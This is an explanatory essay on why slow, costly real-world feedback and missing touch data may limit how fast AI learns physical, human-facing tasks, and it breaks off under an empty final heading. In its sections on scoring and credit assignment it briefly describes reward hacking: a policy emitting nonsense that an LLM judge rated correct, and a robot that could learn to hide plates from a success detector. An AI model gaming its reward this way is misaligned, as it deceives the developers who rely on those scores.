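# Why sensorimotor grounding and slow real-world feedback may limit how fast AI systems learn human-facing tasks

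## What is the claim, and which steps does it depend on?

AI systems improve fastest where practice takes almost no resources and a computer can score every attempt. Chess, programming exercises and many simulated worlds meet both conditions. Work among people, such as clearing a table, driving through a town or calming an angry customer, mostly meets neither. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the outside world therefore limits how fast AI can learn to act in it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the point with two machines.

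Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and those drives produced better data, which developers used to improve the software. By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, that loop has taken more than two decades. They attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

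*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with random moves and knew only the rules of chess. A neural network proposed moves and predicted the result, while a search looked ahead from each position. At the end of each game, the rules determined the score: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to bring its predictions closer to the actual results and its preferred moves closer to those the search had favoured. The updated network played the next games. After four hours of training, the program outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,360 games a second.

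Training time in hours makes AlphaZero look like a more efficient learner than it was, though, because it learned rather little from each of its 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day would need some 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero could play them quickly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, at 40 milliseconds a move, and because the rules of chess are all a program needs to simulate the game perfectly.

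The driving case is less clear. Narayanan's later essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), dates the breakthrough in computer vision to around 2012, so for part of those two decades developers lacked the methods as well as the data. We can't tell from one pair of cases how many of those years were due to slow feedback.

### The terms, at a kitchen table

For a robot that clears a kitchen table after dinner, the *policy* is the learned rule that turns what its cameras show into its next movement. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the table is empty or a glass breaks. The *reward* is the score for that attempt, such as one point if everything reaches the dishwasher unbroken. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries different movements, and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely. AlphaZero learned this way, with each game as an episode and its result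 as the reward.

In *imitation learning* the robot instead learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Often a person has produced these by steering the arm remotely, which roboticists call *teleoperation*. Imitation spares the robot thousands of clumsy first attempts, but somebody has to perform every demonstration. Most robot learning still works like this, according to Levine, in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, the abstract of a 2026 talk about newer methods that let robots improve from their own experience on the job. (Sergey Levine works at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and so has a stake in those methods.)

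A robot may learn from demonstrations that use white plates under a bright lamp, then work for a family that eats off glass plates by candlelight. This difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils is asked to pick up blue ones. Ideally, the robot would manage this without new training. If it can't, the obvious remedy is more demonstrations, but the textbook describes collecting them as often infeasible in realistic settings where robots work with people.

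Many roboticists now rely on *vision-language-action models* to bridge such gaps. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction ("clear the table, but leave the wine") and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a survey, counts only models that generate the control commands themselves and excludes those that select from a set of ready-made skills. Much of the training is imitation learning, since the model typically learns to predict the movements in large collections of demonstrations, each of which combines images, an instruction and a sequence of movements, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes.

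### What counts as human-facing

Human-facing work is work done directly with people or in places built for them. The table-clearing robot and a car on a public road both do this kind of work, and so does a software agent that handles complaints, since it deals with people even though it has no body. A welding arm behind a factory fence does not do human-facing work. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), another survey, contrasts structured factories with homes, where a robot has to follow ordinary speech, handle objects it has never seen and complete long tasks.

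Results in code and mathematics are easier to check. A program passes or fails its tests, often within seconds, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. In the kitchen, a camera can confirm that the table is bare, but it cannot easily confirm that the robot kept the leftovers somebody wanted or put the good glasses where their owner will look for them. The owner may not find out until the next evening. The *outcome delay* is the time between an action and the moment anyone can judge its result.

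The difference is in how easily results can be checked, which does not depend simply on whether the work is physical or digital. Legal arguments consist entirely of text, but Narayanan observes that an AI system cannot write millions of them and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good, as it can with chess moves. Software tasks have the same problem when they go beyond self-contained exercises.

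### The four steps

Narayanan and Kapoor do not number their argument. Applied to human-facing work, and with the physical side spelled out, it comes to four claims:

1. Human-facing tasks need information that text and simulators lack.
2. Skill that a system gains where reward is plentiful does not carry over reliably to those tasks.
3. Feedback from the real world is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous.
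4. Parallel machines and surrogate data (stand-ins for a robot's own experience, such as simulation or video of people) do not fully make up for this.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If text and simulators contained what the robot needs, it could learn to clear tables in a data centre, without practising on real plates. Slow feedback would also matter little if the robot's general skills were so good that it needed only a few minutes to adapt to a new kitchen. If feedback were cheap and quick, the missing information would be easy to collect. Even slow feedback would matter little if ten thousand robots could gather it at once and share the results. Each claim is also a matter of degree, so the argument may apply to kitchen work but not to driving on motorways.

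Narayanan and Kapoor write that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, least of all in a form from which a machine could learn passively. Kitchen work also depends on tacit knowledge. People know how hard to squeeze a wet glass, or how a stack of bowls feels just before it slides, but they could hardly put either into words. These examples support the modest claim that the training data lack some information. A stronger claim is that the robot needs *sensorimotor grounding*, a tie between its internal representations and its own sensing and movement. The modest claim can be true even if the stronger one is false, since measurements from another robot's fingers might supply the missing information perfectly well.

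Informed people disagree most about whether skill carries over to new tasks. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who worries that AI could advance abruptly, asks what happens if training on games, code and simulated environments makes systems so good at learning new tasks that they need little practice on messy ones. Narayanan concedes that such strong generalisation, or truly convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". Evidence could therefore overturn the thesis. But Cotra adds that outsiders do not know what companies train their models on, so they cannot tell whether a model has transferred a skill or has already trained on similar tasks.

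Steve Newman reports a bolder version of her suggestion in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on his blog Second Thoughts. In this version, a superhuman AI programmer might have picked up general abilities, something like a person's capacity to plan and stay on task, that would let it advance quickly in other areas. He offers no measurements to support this. Even if the idea is right about planning, it doesn't settle the wet glass example.

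In Cotra's summary of the thesis about feedback, which Narayanan mostly accepts, developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system's bugs are being fixed. Narayanan adds the consequences of errors, which he treats as separate from the difficulty of collecting data. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes someone's afternoon, whereas a shopping agent that errs may spend someone's money. A kitchen robot that drops a plate does little harm, but one that uses a carving knife near a toddler could seriously injure the child. A sensible developer will not let the robot learn by trial and error in that situation, so it gets the least practice where mistakes are worst.

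Narayanan and Kapoor expect feedback loops to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation, which limits "rapid, parallel learning". People may also refuse to share sensitive data, such as footage of a family kitchen, with AI companies. Levine is more hopeful. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once robots reach basic competence they will go out into the world, collect experience and get better. He sees the start of this "flywheel" as the date to watch, and thought it could come very soon. He added that a robot can start earlier if its job is narrower. A robot that only clears tables may therefore collect plenty of experience, but mostly of that one task.

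Levine's hope is about how fast real experience can accumulate, and he does not dismiss the need for it. According to Heater's (2026) episode summary, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, the hardest part of robotics comes well after the impressive demonstration on camera, in building systems that improve from real-world experience and handle edge cases.

### Moravec's paradox

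People suspected that physical skills were hard for machines long before this debate. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people on the image task until the 2010s.

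The paradox describes which tasks had proved hard but does not explain why. Moravec proposed an evolutionary explanation, that brains have a billion years of experience behind their senses and movements but perhaps less than 100,000 years of practice at abstract thought. Three years later, in *The Universal Robot*, he judged average computers to be a million times less capable than people at perception and control, which suggests that the problem is a shortage of computing power. It matters which account is right because faster chips would fix a shortage of computing power but would do much less for a robot that lacks practice with reliable scores.

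Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real regularity. He writes that nobody has taken a sample of tasks and plotted their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and in tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks fit the pattern Moravec described, so this selection alone could have produced it. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning improved it dramatically, and he warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come just as suddenly.

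His objection about selection is a good one, and it rules out using the paradox as a law for forecasting. It does not refute the four steps, because they depend on the conditions of practice and not on a general claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines.

### Slow to learn, or slow to spread

People who discuss robots and self-driving cars often confuse three claims. The first is that machines cannot learn human-facing work at all. Moravec's phrase "difficult or impossible" allowed for this, but self-driving cars are now poor evidence for it. Narayanan, who is sceptical of fast timelines, says they are already much safer than human drivers. The second claim, which the four steps support, is that machines can learn human-facing work, but more slowly than they learn digital work. The third is that finished machines spread slowly because of law, habit, cost and organisation.

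Electric power shows that a technology's benefits can take decades to spread even when the technology itself has nothing to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul A. David, who found that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos were widespread but their benefits did not appear in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners rearranged whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, a robot could learn to clear tables in a month, and insurers and landlords could then delay its use for a decade.

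Narayanan and Kapoor's terms for these stages are *invention*, the development of new AI methods; *innovation*, the development of products that use them; *adoption*, a person's or firm's decision to use a product; and *diffusion*, the wider social process by which use grows. Newman likewise separates their assumption that progress has to wait for deployment from their assumption that deployment will be as slow as it was for earlier technologies. Someone could accept the first assumption without the second.

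In practice, slow learning and slow adoption reinforce each other. In a slide for a talk, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", because AI now has to learn by doing. If few households buy the robot, it clears few tables and improves slowly, which gives other households little reason to buy one. The number of years a robot takes to learn a task therefore reflects both effects. A cleaner measure of learning is *sample efficiency*, how much the robot improves for each table it clears, together with how long each attempt takes and what it costs.

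## Does a machine need a body to learn physical work?

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition uses more characters the learner cannot read, and looking those up only leads to others. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad used this example to ask how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, since they seem to get their meaning from the people who read them. Harnad proposed a hybrid system in which neural networks would learn to recognise categories of things from sensory input, and the names of those categories would become the symbols the system reasons with.

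Harnad's argument was about programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules, so it does not automatically apply to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts it with John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment that Searle directed at neural networks as well. Searle's complaint was also vaguer, because it concerned understanding, a notion he left unexplained.

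A dictionary becomes useful once the reader has learned enough of its words some other way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) traces this starting vocabulary to "the sensorimotor capacity to pick out their referents", the ability to use senses and movement to identify what the words stand for, and examines how large the vocabulary has to be. If it is small, a robot might need direct experience of only a few things and could learn the rest by reading.

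Rodney Brooks, who was building mobile robots at MIT, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. Typed input and output no longer interested him. Like Moravec, he argued from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part, and he thought reasoning was rather simple once a creature could do both. One of his robots, Allen, would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away without hitting anything. Allen showed that tightly linking sensing and movement can produce sensible behaviour, but this behaviour was much simpler than expert reasoning.

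Language models then became good at the abilities that Brooks had expected to depend on all this, using typed input and output. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks acknowledges that the models became fluent without the grounding in real-world experience "that everyone had expected", and he now limits his claim to hands.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) still defend the broad claim, arguing in *Position* that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can reach "true understanding". They cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which two kittens rode a carousel. One controlled the movement while the other only watched, and although both saw the same things, only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This is good evidence that kittens need active movement, but it leaves open whether neural networks do. Paolo and colleagues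 also define a body so loosely that a router learning from the traffic in a telecommunications network would count as embodied, even though it has no more experience of wet glasses than a language model does.

### Facts, perception and force

A kitchen robot needs to know that wet glass is slippery, spot the glass among the plates, and see that it is wet. It then has to grip the glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and squeeze a little harder when it begins to slip. People call all of these abilities "grounding", but a robot could learn them from very different data. Text contains many facts about glass, and a network can learn perception from images without touching anything. Neither source records fingertip force, so the case for needing a body is stronger for learning force than for learning perception, and weakest for learning facts.

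Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but have never left dry land. They can describe the wind and the waves but have no physical sense of how to steer the boat. The comparison is a fair illustration of the difference between knowing facts and having physical control, although someone who had read the books would probably learn faster on the first day afloat than someone who had read nothing.

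### What language models know about the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely language models' ratings of words match people's. The human ratings came from two earlier psychology studies, of 829 and 3,500 people, which asked, for instance, how arousing the word "flower" is and how much people experience a flower by smell or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used 5,553 words for the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, such as emotional arousal and size, and 4,442 of the same words for six senses and five parts of the body. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no biological body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

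People disagree about such ratings, and the researchers used the agreement between pairs of people as their benchmark. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
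| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that people associate most closely with vision. The strength of this association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across dimensions, compared with 26% for Google's two models. Ratings of touch improved along with those of sight, which suggests that pictures carry some information about how things feel. But the models in each pair may differ in much more than images, and the companies disclose little about their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images.

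The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, and newer models' sensory ratings are much closer to human ones. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. For sensory dimensions, the ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had correlations of 0.85 to 0.88 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It is unclear how close this is to human level, because the paper gives the average ceiling across all dimensions as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. Still, the models closed most of the sensory gap without having a body.

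They may not have needed pictures for this either. Qwen3 8B, a text model from Alibaba, reached 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images, reached only 0.30. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is some evidence against the idea that images supply the missing senses.

The models remained weak on movement, with correlations of 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones. However, this score measures only how strongly people relate a word to self-motion, so it provides little evidence about a model's knowledge of hands.

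The same models did much worse when nobody told them which features to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list properties of abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and purely verbal ones. No model's pattern of answers had a correlation above about 0.37 with the human pattern, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment, with concrete nouns, the models' correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. A robot's planning software might therefore contain the information that wet glass is slippery and still leave it out of a plan, though the experiments did not test plans.

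Text also preserves some of the structure of colour and space. Chlapanis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Abdou and colleagues recovered aspects of how people perceive colour from text alone, and Gurnee and Tegmark found coordinates of space and time in the internal activity of language models. Xu and colleagues review research which found that people born with little or no sight have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people. They learned what red is like largely from conversation, and a language model can do something similar, although it needs far more words than a person hears in a lifetime.

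All these studies measure whether a model can predict what people report about their experience, and training on more text can improve those predictions. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. This raised the correlation between the pattern of similarities among English words in the model's ratings and the pattern in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58 and also improved the model's ratings of movement, although the Dutch data covered only the senses. But training on sensory ratings in a question-and-answer format improved the model's ratings only slightly. So the model had learned to fill in a questionnaire more like a person would, and even this skill depended on the form of the questions.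 There is no reason to expect such training to improve a physical skill like holding a glass.

### Brooks's case for touch

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with numb fingertips, and it takes her four times as long. She makes several failed attempts at the box, cannot pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the one she finally gets. She could see as well as before, and she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

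A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and in how large an area they cover. Some, called Meissner corpuscles, detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before a wet glass falls. Others respond to stretched skin. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for length and tension.

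A video of a hand shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. A hand with a firm hold on a glass can look the same on camera as one about to drop it. Brooks therefore doubts that robots can become dexterous by watching people, an approach some humanoid robot companies are counting on. He points out that engineers have spent more than a century learning to record, store and transmit sound and pictures but have no comparable technology for touch. Teleoperation doesn't solve the problem, because the person steering the robot usually feels little or nothing of what it touches.

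Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had chosen the input well. Speech software, for example, usually cuts the microphone signal into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands before learning from it. These methods go back to telephone engineers who needed to know which parts of a voice a listener could do without. Image networks receive pixels in a grid, and their built-in structure treats a cat in one corner like a cat in another. Language models receive text already divided into words and pieces of words by a separate program. Brooks infers that a robot hand will need equally well-chosen touch signals, and researchers do not yet know what those are.

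This argument combines two problems that I would separate if the robot were mine to build, because

 only one of them concerns missing information. Filtering a recording of speech adds nothing to it, so the filter makes learning easier, and a learner with more data or computing power might manage without it. Fingertip force is mostly absent from a video to begin with. A network can guess at some of it, since a sponge visibly changes shape under pressure, but a glass does not.

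Plenty of housework needs little touch. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robotics company Robust.AI, on why robots can already fold towels and T-shirts. The job takes little force at the wrist, the hand only has to open and close, the robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Holson's counterexamples include cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. (Robust.AI builds wheeled warehouse robots, and Brooks writes that investors have asked him why anyone would want those when humanoids are coming, so he has a stake in the answer.)

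The match videos are weaker evidence about robots than about people. The woman had relied on feeling in her fingertips all her life and had no time to practise without it. A robot that never had a sense of touch might compensate with a wrist camera and slower movements. A direct test would train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch signals and compare how many demonstrations it needed. Brooks argues from human physiology and does not include such a comparison.

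Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has a promising way to record movement and touch together. They attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. When the wearer moves their fingers, the robot's fingers move too, and touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. The wearer feels some of the force through the joints. The recordings still leave out much of what a human hand senses.

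### Which part of the claim limits learning speed

The number of glasses a robot has to pick up before it stops dropping them doesn't depend on whether a language model understands the word "glass". Robots could learn quickly or slowly while Harnad's question and the broad claim about true understanding remained unsettled. Paolo and colleagues even expect embodied agents to train in simulators. If they are right about understanding and the simulators are good enough, an agent could get the interaction it needs as fast as a computer can simulate it.

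Facts about objects hardly limit learning speed, since language models can already supply most of them. Perception takes more data, but a camera can collect it without handling anything, and any number of networks can learn from the same recording. Force data is harder to collect because a hand has to touch real objects, and it can only do so as fast as it can move. As the MIT glove shows, the hand need not belong to the robot that learns from it, so a machine needs records of contact but not strictly a body of its own.

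How much this slows a robot down depends on how many contacts it needs. At one grasp a minute, a single robot could make 480 grasps in an eight-hour day. Three million grasps would take it nearly six years, even running around the clock.

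## Why is feedback from the real world slow?

Suppose the kitchen robot takes four minutes to clear a table. It can make 15 attempts an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day, and ten such robots can make 1,200. More generally:

episodes per day = machines × working hours × episodes per hour

How fast the robots improve depends on how many episodes they complete and how much they learn from each. AlphaZero's developers could get more games by adding chips. To get more episodes, a robotics company has to buy and maintain more robots, and it can do little to shorten the time a robot takes to clear a table.

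### Real time, resets and repairs

*When Bits Hit Atoms*, a short essay about physical AI, mainly argues that more processors do not shorten real-world time and that the physical world has no reset command. A glass takes just as long to fall however fast the computer is. One line of code can put every plate back on the table in a simulator, but somebody has to do it in a kitchen. If that takes two minutes, each attempt takes six minutes instead of four, and the robot manages 10 an hour. A robot that alternately lays and clears the table can set up its own next attempt, but it can't repair a glass it has broken.

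The essay also goes too far in saying that contact with reality will always become the bottleneck. If the robot can learn a task in twenty attempts, it finishes practising in 80 minutes, which is an acceptable wait.

Robots also break down. A robot that spends a third of its shift waiting for repairs makes 80 attempts a day instead of 120. Irpan (2024), in *tragedies of reality*, writes that much robot hardware is experimental and so fails more easily than a laptop, but he attributes most of the difficulty to the physical world itself. A robot's sensors are unreliable, its movements are imprecise, and other things can change its surroundings. When performance suddenly drops, the cause may be the model or a change in the surroundings, or the roboticists may have read too much into a few bad runs. Irpan recalls inventing conspiracy theories with colleagues to explain such drops. Looking for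 the cause delays the next improvement, and a count of episodes leaves out that time.

### Scoring an attempt

When a program crashes, the error message usually includes the line of code where it failed. When a gripper drops a cup, it may have squeezed too weakly, let the cup slip or closed in the wrong place, but the robot gets no message identifying the cause. REFLECT, a 2023 system, uses a vision-language model to infer the causes of such failures. *Fundamental Differences*, a chapter of an online survey, puts its accuracy at 69 to 79%, depending on the task. Newer models may well do better.

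Developers often need to know only whether an attempt succeeded. They can train a *success detector*, a network that labels a video of the attempt as a success or a failure, so that a person doesn't have to watch 120 videos a day. However, the detector's mistakes become part of the reward. If it counts a plate hidden from the camera behind the toaster as cleared, the robot may learn to put plates there.

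Even careful testing can miss flaws that appear only once a system is in use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

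### One result, many actions

A robot that sends its motors ten commands a second sends 2,400 in four minutes. If its only reward is one point for clearing the table without breaking anything, the training algorithm has to infer from that single result which commands helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained to Patel in October 2025 how reinforcement learning usually deals with it. For example, a language model might make a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and reach the right answer in three. Training then makes every step in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The method still works because, over many attempts, useless steps appear in failures as well as successes, so their effects tend to cancel out. A data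 centre can run a hundred attempts quickly, but the kitchen robot would need almost seven hours.

Software agents have the same difficulty. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on language models that use tools over many turns, assumes a reward of 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails, regardless of the number of turns.

An obvious remedy is to give *intermediate rewards*, such as a point for each plate that reaches the dishwasher. The robot then gets feedback every few seconds, but on a slightly different task. It might rush the plates and neglect the glasses, or take a plate out and put it back for a second point. Karpathy says it isn't obvious how to give partial credit automatically. AI companies have tried using language models to judge unfinished work, and he describes a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions had turned into nonsense ending in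 "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that example to the judge's training, but other nonsense will still get high scores. He thinks such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

A less crude option is a *learned value function*, a network that predicts from the current situation how well the episode will end. AlphaZero used one for chess. If the predicted chance of finishing without breakage falls from 90% to 50% when the robot stacks a bowl on a wine glass, training can discourage that action without waiting for the glass to break. The predictions are learned from earlier episodes, so they are least reliable in situations the robot has rarely met, and the policy learns from their errors. Relying more on final results reduces this bias, but it makes the training signal noisier again, so the robot needs more episodes.

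### When an attempt can do harm

Learning by trial and error requires a robot to try actions whose results nobody knows yet. Developers can make this safer by slowing the arm down, using plastic plates or having a person stand by with a stop button, but each precaution limits throughput. At half speed the robot makes seven or eight attempts an hour, and if every robot needs its own supervisor, developers need more staff to run more robots.

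Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to be strictest where AI would have to learn from experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing or economic policy. They write that societies probably will not, and should not, let companies scale up such experiments quickly. Software can need the same caution because, as Karpathy points out, a single mistake in production code can leak the personal data of millions of people.

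### How many clean runs are enough?

A family that owns good glasses will want to know how often the robot breaks one before letting it near them. If the robot fails in a proportion *p* of its episodes, the chance that it completes *n* in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose it has just done so. Every value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely can then be ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

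*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the four-minute task.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free episodes | Robot-hours | 96 robots working nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 | about a quarter of an hour |
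| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 21 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 200,000 | 87 days |

A single robot could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a thousand in 25 eight-hour days. For a family that eats at home every evening, that rate would mean roughly one broken glass every three years. One in a million is a more sensible target for accidents that injure someone, but no small laboratory could demonstrate it this way.

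These are minimum figures, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3,000 episodes to about 4,700. If the success detector misses one failure in five, the robot needs 3,750 apparently clean episodes instead of 3,000, and the developers have to know the detector's miss rate.

The rule also assumes that the test episodes resemble those in actual use. Irpan's examples from games show how badly this assumption can fail. In one, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in leading Go programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned that program's strategy from its game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program that could beat practically any human playing normally. The top-ranked program's failure rate therefore depended on its opponent. Irpan thinks it unfair to draw sweeping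 conclusions from this, since robustness was not the developers' main goal. Still, a robot that has cleared 3,000 tables in a laboratory may fail in a home where a young child puts spaghetti into it.

### The same calculation for road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 0.0000000109 for each mile. Three divided by *p* is about 275 million, the number of miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

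Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which greatly increases the number of miles needed to show that they are safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. The cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower at all. That would take the hundred cars about 500 years. The human death rate also changes in the meantime. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, well above the 2013 figure.

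Developers can get an answer sooner by counting less serious events. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a machine matches those rates takes 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The hundred cars could drive either distance in two months or less. Developers can also count *near misses*, such as hard braking or a cyclist passing within half a metre, which happen even more often. But human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and a machine may not have the same ratio. It might rarely scrape a bumper in a car park yet fail to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway. Even the human figures are uncertain, since Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

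The 275 million miles are needed to prove that a car is safe, but it might learn to drive safely in far fewer. The need for proof can slow learning when companies or regulators wait for it before letting more cars onto the road. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't prove safety before release, and they recommend adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars released early might become as good as human drivers sooner and save lives overall, but a crash might cause a backlash that stops the industry.

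### The march of nines

These calculations apply to a fixed policy, but a learning robot's policy keeps changing. Evidence from 3,000 clean episodes is about the policy that produced them. If developers then train the robot to handle wine glasses better, the new version may start dropping forks, so strictly speaking they have to start counting again. With weekly updates, two robots running nonstop could test each version for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Testing for one in a million would take about 1,200 robots.

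In practice, developers reuse some of the evidence from the old policy. They can replay recorded situations and check that the new policy chooses the same movements in nearly all of them. This is reasonable for common situations, but it is weaker evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred thousand attempts, because the recordings may contain few or none of them. For cars, Kalra and Paddock estimate that confirming a change in performance takes many millions of miles of driving.

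Karpathy calls the slow climb towards reliability a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes, in his experience, the same amount of work. He isn't sure whether his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, so this is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement. The experience has left him unimpressed by demonstrations, including a flawless ride he took in an early Waymo car around 2014. Under the formula for clean runs, one perfect drive rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence.

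Each nine of reliability needs ten times as much evidence as the last, so every nine can take equal work only if data collection grows as fast as reliability. When a robot succeeds 90% of the time, its engineers get a failure to study every 40 minutes on average. At 99.9%, they wait 67 hours. To keep seeing failures at the old rate, the company needs a hundred times as many robots or a way to provoke failures. If it can do neither, the later nines will take longer than the first.

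### More machines, same number of rounds

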